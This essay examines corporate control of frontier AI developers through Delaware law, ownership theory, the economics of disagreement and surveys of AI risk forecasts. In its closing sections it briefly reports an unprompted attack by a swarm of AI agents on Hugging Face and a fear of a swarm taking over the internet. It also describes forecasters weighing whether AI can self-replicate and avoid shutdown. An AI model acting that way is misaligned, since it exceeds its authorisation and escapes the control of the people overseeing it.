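# Who should control frontier AI developers when investors, boards and the public disagree

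## Who controls a company, and through which rights?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their founders, investors, directors and employees, and the public that lives with their products, disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much good it will do. Financial interests explain part of this disagreement, but some would remain without them, because people can honestly interpret the evidence about systems that do not yet exist in different ways. Someone still has to decide whether to release a model, how fast to train the next one and who runs the company. Economists and lawyers have long asked who should make such decisions in ordinary companies. OpenAI and Anthropic complicate this question because each has given power over its board to a mission guardian, a body whose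 task is to protect a purpose other than profit.

### Shares, directors and the chief executive

A share usually gives its holder a vote, a claim on any profit the company pays out, and a claim on what is left if the company closes. It does not give the holder a right to run the business. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board picks the chief executive. The rules come from the company's founding charter (its "certificate of incorporation"), its bylaws, and the law of the state where it incorporates. For most large American companies, that state is Delaware (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

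The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives a corporation's board the power to direct its business, unless the charter says otherwise. Under the *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share has one vote by default, shareholders elect directors every year, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time, with or without a reason. A company may, however, divide its board into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove directors early only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. With three equal groups, a new majority owner needs two annual elections to take over the board.

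In Delaware, the board hires and fires the chief executive, as *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, explains. Even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot normally do so directly. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) covers a case in which a majority shareholder tried, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, invalidated the appointments. Shareholders may amend the bylaws, but they cannot use an amendment to take over the management of the company. A majority owner who wants a different chief executive must therefore replace directors first and then rely on the new ones to act.

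Shareholders do decide a few matters themselves. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter requires their vote before a company sells substantially everything it owns. Most of the rest of the law is optional, and Delaware Corporate Law's *About Delaware’s General Corporation Law* calls the mandatory provisions "minimal". Founders and investors use that freedom heavily. Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* describes a contract that required the board to get chief executive Ken Moelis's approval before making many decisions and let him select a majority of the directors. A shareholder sued, arguing that the contract broke the rule that the board manages the company. The Court of Chancery largely agreed in 2024, and later that year the state legislature changed the law to allow such contracts.

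### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe two duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves, and it forbids them to break the law for profit.

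Courts then apply the "business judgment rule". If most of the directors had no personal interest in a decision, and made it carefully and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. Courts are stricter about deals in which directors have a personal stake. Under the Delaware Code, such a deal is safe from challenge if informed directors without a stake approve it, if shareholders without a stake approve it, or if it is fair to the company. Because the law is much stricter about self-interest than about error, a director who sincerely believes that a model is too dangerous to release has broad protection, as does a colleague who sincerely believes the opposite, and these duties do not settle which of them should prevail.

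McDonnell and Rozenshtein read Delaware law as requiring directors to put shareholders' returns first when safety and profit truly conflict. But in practice the business judgment rule gives cautious managers much room, because they can usually present caution as good for the company in the long run. It is less clear what happens to directors who openly admit that their caution will permanently cost shareholders money.

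The public benefit corporation (PBC) exists partly to remove that doubt. It is a for-profit company with shareholders and an elected board, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A director satisfies this duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

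Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they are meant to weigh, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance those interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $100 billion, they would therefore need $2 billion of stock if it is unlisted, but only $2 million if it is listed. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has served its stated benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

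McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a public benefit corporation (PBC) can use the public interest as a pretext and that little in the legal form will stop it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that scholars also doubt the form adds much, because the business judgment rule already lets directors of ordinary companies consider outsiders' interests. The PBC form lets a board openly put safety ahead of profit but does not require it to, and shareholders still choose the board unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

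A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can earn money but cannot distribute profit to owners, and its directors owe their duties to the organization's purposes. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court decided a family's fight over a foundation, and many of the claims depended on whether the directors had acted consistently with the foundation's charitable purpose. Usually only a fellow director or the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can bring such a claim. The attorney general takes an active role, even in small matters. When a Delaware court considered a request in April 2026 to confirm the election of a foundation's sole director, the attorney general accepted the election but disputed the date it took effect (Delaware Courts, 2026).

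Nonprofit boards also tend to choose their own successors. Because nobody outside the board can vote them out, directors can protect the nonprofit's purpose from investors, but lazy or mistaken directors can also keep their seats.

### Profit without votes, votes without profit

*Control rights* are rights to make a company's decisions, or to choose and remove the people who make them. *Income rights* are rights to a share of the company's profits, or of its value when somebody buys it. An ordinary share carries both in fixed proportion, but the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights and with almost any claim on profit.

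Plover, an invented AI company, has 100 ordinary shares. Its founder, Mara, owns 20 and investors own 80. Mara has a fifth of the profits and a fifth of the votes, and the investors can replace every director if they act together.

Suppose Plover's charter gives each of Mara's shares ten votes. Mara then holds 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, but still receives only a fifth of the profits. This is a dual-class structure, which is common among technology companies. Plover then gives its staff 25 new shares that carry profit but no votes, which reduces everyone else's share of the profits without changing anyone's voting power. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), a ruling on the dating-app company's share classes, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that non-voting stock lets insiders keep control regardless of their economic ownership.

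Last, Plover creates a single "class T" share and gives it to an independent trustee. The share pays nothing, but its holder elects three of the five directors.

| Holder | Share of profit | Share of ordinary votes | Directors the holder can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 64% | 29% | 0 |
| Mara | 16% | 71% | 2 |
| Staff | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Trustee | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The trustee can fill a majority of the board seats without any share of the profit, while the investors, who have most of the profit, cannot fill any. If the trustee's three directors lose confidence in Mara as chief executive, they can dismiss her by three votes to two, despite her 71%. Only the holder of the class T share can remove those directors without cause. A charter amendment that weakened the class T share would also need that class's approval, because the Delaware Code gives each class a separate vote on changes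 that harm its rights.

Plover could also tie votes to events. Delaware law allows a share's voting power to depend on facts outside the charter, provided the charter states clearly how those facts affect it. The class T share might elect one director until Plover has raised $1 billion and three after that. *Contingent control* is an arrangement in which control passes from one party to another when a stated event occurs.

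### Why the right to decide matters

It matters who holds the votes in a company because real contracts are incomplete. If investors, founders and staff could agree in advance on what the company would do in every situation, a court would enforce the plan and the votes would hardly matter. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Nobel Prize, 2016) explains the central idea of the work that won Oliver Hart a share of that year's prize: a contract that cannot specify what to do in some future event must specify who decides when the parties disagree.

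Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants a second run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. If the printer owns the press, the printer can refuse until the publisher offers an acceptable price. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these "residual" rights, meaning every right over an asset that the owner has not given away by contract and that the government or somebody else has not taken by force.

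Control also affects what people do before anyone uses it. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) imagine a chef on a yacht who can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and useless anywhere else. No contract settles the chef's reward beforehand, so the parties bargain afterwards and split the 240 evenly among everyone whose consent is needed. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer and would receive only 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine, even though it is worth more than the 100 spent learning it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains only with the customer, receives 120, and learns the cuisine.

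Hart and Moore add that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, and needs ownership only when it wants control. Similarly, an investor and an AI developer can agree in advance how to divide revenue, but not whether to release a model whose abilities are still unknown, or how much testing is enough for a danger nobody has yet described. For those decisions, the contract can do little more than specify who decides.

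The theory makes two assumptions that fit AI developers badly. The first is that both sides agree on what each option is worth. In Grossman and Hart's model they also have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost once the situation is clear, so they always reach the decision that is best for the two of them. Control affects only how they share the gain and what they invest beforehand. The second assumption is that the decision affects only the two sides, which leaves out anyone outside the bargain, such as members of the public whom the decision harms.

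### The parties and their levers

An investor can have *formal control*, the legal right to make a decision, without *real control*, the practical ability to get it carried out. Investors in young companies usually have some of each. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the normal bargain with venture capital firms, which fund young companies in return for shares. Under this bargain, the firms receive board seats and "preferred" shares with special privileges, and through the board they influence who joins and leaves senior management. They also hold the money for the next funding round. Other parties have means of influence that are not written into any company charter.

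| Party | Main lever |
|---|---|
| Founders | Shares with extra votes, board seats, vetoes written into contracts, the loyalty of staff |
| Employees | Leaving together, with skills that are hard to replace |
| Investors | Board seats, vetoes over major transactions, refusing further money |
| Suppliers of computing power | Withholding or repricing the chips and data centers that models need |
| Mission guardians | Choosing and removing directors |
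| State attorneys general | Going to court to hold a charity's directors to its purpose |
| Regulators | Rules that bind the company whatever its charter provides |

The attorney general's charity powers apply to an AI company only if a charity controls it or owns part of it. Regulators' authority doesn't depend on a charity's involvement. Delaware's corporate law covers only relations among shareholders, directors and officers, and every company must also obey state and federal law wherever it operates.

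Employees and computing suppliers often own shares as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders" when they have a large financial stake and also provide something the company cannot do without. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defenses against shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but not against superstakeholders, who can apply pressure without a vote by threatening to stop the work. It relies heavily on a single episode at OpenAI, and describes its account of what happened there as partly speculative. The mechanism is still plausible. Hart and Moore's theory rests on the power to exclude people from an asset, and that power is worth less when those people can quickly take their skills to a competitor.

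## How does disagreement differ from a conflict of interest?

Suppose Mara, the founder of a fictional company called Plover, wants to release a new model, and one of the trustee's directors wants to hold it back. They may have a conflict of interest because Mara has more to gain from the release, or they may want the same outcome but disagree about how the model will behave once the public has it. Either dispute would produce the same vote, but a remedy for one may not resolve the other.

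### Definitions and a test

People have a *conflict of interest* when they differ in what they stand to gain or lose from a decision, whatever they believe. They *disagree* when they hold different beliefs about what will work or what will happen, even after sharing their information. Economists usually represent disagreement by giving people different *priors*, the probabilities they start with before seeing any particular evidence.

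Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model pure disagreement between a decision maker and an adviser. Both lose the same amount if the decision turns out wrong, so they would make the same choice if they knew the facts. They differ only in their initial beliefs about the facts. One example in the paper is a firm choosing between two technologies, where every employee wants the better one but they disagree about which it is.

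A conflict of interest would end if each party bore the full gains and losses of the decision, but a disagreement would continue. Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer 100 and may cause harm that costs outsiders 1,000. If the probability of harm is *p*, the release is worth 100 − 1,000*p* to everyone taken together. It breaks even when *p* is 10% and is worth making only if *p* is lower.

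A developer who ignores outsiders expects to earn 100 whatever the risk, so it releases even if harm is certain. If it must pay for all the harm, its expected gain becomes 100 − 1,000*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm, and it releases only when it thinks the risk is below 10%. Outsiders who bear the danger and get none of the profit have the opposite bias. They would refuse a release with a 1% risk, even though it is worth 90 overall, but would accept it if they received a large enough share of the profit.

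Suppose the developer does count the harm to outsiders, but puts its probability at 2%. It expects a net gain of 80, which is the profit of 100 minus an expected harm of 20, so it releases the model. A critic who counts the same harm but puts its probability at 20% expects a net loss of 100 and opposes the release. Liability would not resolve this disagreement, because it only makes the developer pay an expected cost of 20 that it had already subtracted. Offering the critic the whole profit would not help either, because the critic had already counted it.

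| Decision maker | Belief about the risk | Expected gain without liability | Expected gain with full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores outsiders | 20% | 100: releases | −100: refuses |
| Ignores outsiders | 2% | 100: releases | 80: releases |
| Counts the harm | 2% | 80: releases | 80: releases |
| Counts the harm | 20% | −100: refuses | −100: refuses |

A developer that ignores harm to outsiders and puts the risk at 2% has both a conflict of interest with the public and a disagreement with the critic. Liability would remove the conflict, but the developer would still release the model because it believes the risk is low. Differences in belief change the decision only when the beliefs fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. People who put the risk at 2% and 8% would both release the model, while people who put it at 9% and 11% would disagree about whether to release it. These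 figures are invented, and the arithmetic does not settle whose probability should count.

### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people trust each other and tell each other their probabilities face to face, those probabilities become common knowledge.

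Aumann gives the example of two people who have a coin with an unknown bias and start out treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, exchanging figures once may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four. But each can learn a little more about the other's evidence from each revised figure, and the theorem implies that they will continue the exchange until their figures match.

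The proof averages probabilities over all the situations consistent with the two people's common knowledge. The first person's detailed information may differ between these situations, but they always arrive at the same probability, *q*₁, so their average is also *q*₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is *q*₂. Since both people started with the same prior, their averages over the same set of situations must be equal, so *q*₁ equals *q*₂.

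*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that relaxes most of Aumann's assumptions. People who are nearly certain of each other's opinions can differ only slightly. Similar results hold for people with limited computing power, and for people with many biases if some part of their mind can recognize and correct for those biases. The results still depend on the assumption of common priors, under which people with the same information must hold the same beliefs.

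Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that Aumann's proof needs assumptions, beyond a common prior, that his statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates on it correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and know each other's probabilities, but still disagree because one of these assumptions fails.

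### Should people have the same priors?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. Morris also argues that the assumption of common priors will fail to explain important features of the world, because it makes public disagreement impossible and such disagreement seems common among apparently rational people.

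*Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) cites a survey that followed American opinion through the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments, after a trial that both groups could watch, the figures were 70% and 12%. Several days after the acquittal, they were 63% and 15%. The disagreement was public and it lasted, but differing priors need not be the cause. The two groups may have had different information from their experiences of the police.

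There is also no agreed account of where priors should come from. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that the standard Bayesian theory of belief begins with a prior and explains only how people update it. This gap matters most for new technologies, where there is little past evidence to bring different priors closer together.

On the other side, Cowen and Hanson report a common argument for Harsanyi's view: it would be disturbing if the honest opinions of witnesses or jurors depended on personal traits unrelated to what they knew about the crime. They illustrate what common priors would require with two witnesses, John and Mary, who glimpse a speeding car. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary accepts that John would share her belief given the same information, she has no good reason to trust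 her own glimpse more just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, John should give her view more weight too. Cowen and Hanson suggest that real disputes last because each person starts out assuming that they reason better than others, and they call typical disagreements dishonest because people criticize this assumption when others make it.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people who keep a prior that differs from everyone else's must believe that the process that produced theirs was specially connected to the truth. This is hard to believe if people get their priors from ordinary genetic or cultural inheritance. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson's later explanation of the paper, gives the example of a person who learns that somebody has just tampered with their brain and given them a new prior at random, and who would presumably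 want the old one back. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a reply to Hanson, shares the intuition but finds it unclear how a reasoner could apply it in practice.

Hanson and Morris could both be right, because Hanson's argument is about how people ought to reason and Morris's is about which assumption explains what people do. What people do matters more in deciding who should control a company, since directors who would agree if they reasoned perfectly can still cast opposite votes. Cowen and Hanson themselves observe that people who have learned about Aumann's theorem still often disagree.

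*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the idea that "anything can happen" without common priors, which would let differing priors explain any behavior. Che and Kartik's model supports this rejection because it derives definite predictions from differing priors.

### Disagreement when nobody gains from it

In an experiment, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested whether people reach agreement when they have enough information to do so. They ran eight sessions with six undergraduates each, and each session had three sets of bets. In each set they picked one of four urns at random. Every urn had one compartment that was mostly red or mostly green, and another that was mostly black or mostly white, always three balls to one. The subjects knew what each urn contained and bet on which of two groups the chosen urn belonged to:

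- Group 1: the green-and-white urn and the red-and-black urn
- Group 2: the green-and-black urn and the red-and-white urn

Knowing the main color in one compartment doesn't help a subject choose between Group 1 and Group 2 without knowing the main color in the other. Each subject first saw one private draw from the red-and-green compartment, and then everyone saw 14 public draws. In half of the sets, all the public draws came from the black-and-white compartment. If most of those balls were black, a subject who had privately seen red should favor Group 1, and a subject who had seen green should favor Group 2. The same public evidence therefore moved their judgments in opposite directions, and disagreement rose with more draws. In the other sets, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement tended to fall.

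After the last draw, Andreoni and Mylovanov showed everyone the total bets from all earlier rounds and let them bet once more. Rational subjects who trusted each other's reasoning could have used these totals to reach agreement, but disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 sets. Subjects went against the majority of earlier bets in only 16 of 144 cases, but that majority had picked the right group in 21 of the 24 sets.

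On average, subjects gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave other people's. Most of this difference came from about 20% of the subjects, who had favored one group after the first draw, when the evidence pointed to neither. These subjects gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of others'. The rest gave their own bets about 50% more weight, a difference that could be due to chance.

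In Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment, 48 students earned about $20 each for guessing about colored balls in urns. Each student's pay depended only on their own bets, so a conflict of interest could not have caused their disagreements. Differing priors are also an unlikely cause, because everyone knew what the urns contained and how the experimenters chose them. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute the disagreements to students doubting each other's reasoning too much. The results cannot show how common such doubt is on company boards, but they suggest that showing people the evidence resolves disagreement better than telling them what others concluded from it.

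### Beliefs that follow interests

An interest can produce a sincere belief. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field, which is impossible for nearly all of them. Cowen and Hanson argue that such beliefs are useful to the people who hold them. A salesman is more persuasive if he believes in his product, and even more persuasive if he thinks its features convinced him.

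Suppose Mara would put the risk of harm at 12% if she read the evidence impartially, but the prospect of earning 100 has unconsciously lowered her estimate to 2%. She honestly expects a net gain of 80. If she then learns that she must pay for any harm, she still expects to gain and still releases. By the liability test this is a disagreement, even though her interest caused it. Liability might have prevented the bias if it had applied before she formed her view, because too low an estimate would then have put her own money at risk.

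Critics can also have motives, which need not be financial. Several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would destroy their identity or risk paralyzing self-doubt. The survey evidence is about people's opinions of themselves, so it makes motivated belief about AI risk plausible but does not measure it.

### Differing values and private information

People's choices alone may not reveal whether they differ in beliefs or in values. The critic who refuses the release may put the probability of harm at 20% and count the harm as 1,000. Someone else may put the probability at 5% but count the same harm as 4,000, perhaps because they give deaths more weight than lost income. Both expect a net loss of 100, so both refuse. *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni, 2007) shows that, in the standard theory, many combinations of probabilities and values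 fit the same choices, even if an observer also sees how the person responds to new evidence. Karni can identify people's beliefs only by adding assumptions, including that people can influence how likely the outcomes are.

A more direct way to separate the two is to ask what each person would do if they agreed on the probability of harm. At 5%, someone who counts the harm as 1,000 expects a net gain of 50 and would release the model, while someone who counts it as 4,000 would still refuse. Better forecasts will not settle their dispute, because they have different values.

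Private information can also look like disagreement. Mara's 2% may come from test results the director has not seen. If so, showing the director the results could end the dispute. Sharing only the figure may not be enough, because the director cannot tell whether Mara has seen reassuring results or is just an optimist.

Sethi and Yildiz analyze this problem in a model in which people truthfully announce their beliefs, revise them, and announce them again. If people don't know each other's priors, and those priors are unrelated, some information never comes out, however long they talk, and in a large group communication breaks down entirely. If the priors are related, all the information eventually comes out, but people need more rounds and much more statistical skill to extract it.

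In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser with the same goals as the decision maker still hides evidence that would move the decision away from what the adviser thinks is right, so secrecy alone does not prove a conflict of interest.

Private information may also explain less disagreement than it seems to. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who share a prior but lack the computing power to reason perfectly. If their estimates meet some simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the average size of their errors. Private information about the world cannot explain that second disagreement.

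### What evidence could tell them apart

| Source of the dispute | What could end it | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Making each party bear the full gains and losses | People change their position when their pay or liability changes, but not their stated probabilities |
| Motivated belief | Removing the stake before people form a view | The same person's estimates shift after their stake changes, without new evidence |
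| Private information | Showing everyone the underlying evidence | Estimates move together after disclosure |
| Differing values | Bargaining or voting | People accept the same probability but still choose differently |
| Differing priors | Enough shared evidence to outweigh the starting points | A gap remains after disclosure among people with similar stakes and values |

If people with shares in AI companies were more optimistic than people without them, that would be weak evidence of motivated belief. Optimists are more likely to join or invest in such companies, so their optimism may be why they hold shares. Tracking whether the same people's views change as they gain or sell shares would be more informative.

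Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report what they believe. Andreoni and Mylovanov awarded 10 points for each winning bet and charged one point more for each additional bet on the same group. A subject who thought one group 65% likely did best by placing six bets on it and three on the other. An AI company could use a similar scheme for events that happen soon, such as whether a model fails an outside safety test. The scheme would work badly for a catastrophe that may never happen, or after which nobody could collect the reward.

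People's attitudes to further research are another clue. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who merely disagrees expects new evidence to persuade the decision maker, and so has a reason to look for it, while an adviser with different preferences but the same beliefs does not expect this. A director who presses for more tests and says in advance which results would change their mind is therefore behaving more like someone with a different belief than someone with a different interest, though a director who simply wants delay can also ask for more tests.

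## What do the people around AI developers disagree about?

Mara and the trustee's director disagreed only about how likely releasing a model was to cause harm. People around real AI developers also disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, whether slowing down helps if rivals carry on, and how much the companies could be worth. These beliefs affect whom they want in control. For example, a director who expects AI to surpass experts in 2028 rather than 2050 has to rely on the people who hold power now instead of leaving the hardest decisions to later boards and legislators.

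### How soon AI will surpass human experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster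 in 2047.

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that improves AI is likely to cause a burst of progress, or "intelligence explosion", in 2027. It put that forecast in the title of its November 2026 timelines update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

Recent progress in AI supports the shorter forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics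 by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Forecasters who underestimated progress in programming and mathematics could still be right about the remaining occupations, but they deserve less trust than they did a year ago.

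Company leaders have a financial reason to predict fast progress, because such predictions attract investors. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the AI Futures Project sells no models and also expects very fast progress, so people can hold this belief without a financial interest in it. Leaders also see models that the panel has not seen, which could explain some of the gap, though nobody has measured how much.

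### How likely a catastrophe is

Answers to questions about AI catastrophe depend on which event the question describes and who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides the 2026 expert figures, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News.

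| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, assuming rapid progress to 2030 | The same | Median 10% |
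| 1,770 American adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% call it somewhat or very likely |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimate of the danger is five times as high in the rapid scenario, so people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Evidence about the speed of progress arrives every month and should narrow that part of the disagreement.

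The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a disaster smaller than extinction, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put the chance at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. The public seems more frightened than the experts in the poll, perhaps because people call extinction "somewhat likely" without having a probability above one half in mind. Experts and the public differ more clearly on the benefits. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

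Survey results also depend on who takes part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the 2023 researchers, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. Surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite problem, since people who expect good things from a field are more likely to work in it.

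### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether exchanging arguments closes these gaps. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

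Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. All eleven "concerned" participants were such experts. They were recruited through the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

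The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments caused only part of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

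The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

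Much of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. On the shorter horizon, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

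This disagreement looks very much like the result of differing priors. The two sides shared their evidence, and the project gave neither a financial reason to refuse to change their minds, although some of the concerned participants may have had careers that depended on the risk being serious. Each side may also have distrusted the other's reasoning, as some of the students did in Andreoni and Mylovanov's betting experiment. The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the project shows that capable people can still disagree after long argument, but not how often they do.

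Past accuracy does not show which side is better either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

Even with a gap this wide, the two groups can still vote the same way. One skeptic thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. In the earlier example, a release that earned 100 and risked a harm of 1,000 broke even at a 10% risk, which lies between the two groups' final estimates. If the harm counts as 100,000, the break-even point falls to 0.1% and both groups would refuse. The comparison is rough, because their estimates cover all AI until 2100 and a single release would carry only part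 of that risk.

### Whether slowing down helps if rivals do not

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would allow enough progress on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) to greatly reduce the danger.

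Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has also argued against pausing alone. Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier* repeats the company's statement that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider public deliberation that is missing.

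Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shares much of Amodei's fear but draws a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so if America slowed down alone, it would lose its lead before the work was done. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The two disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, which neither has a way to measure.

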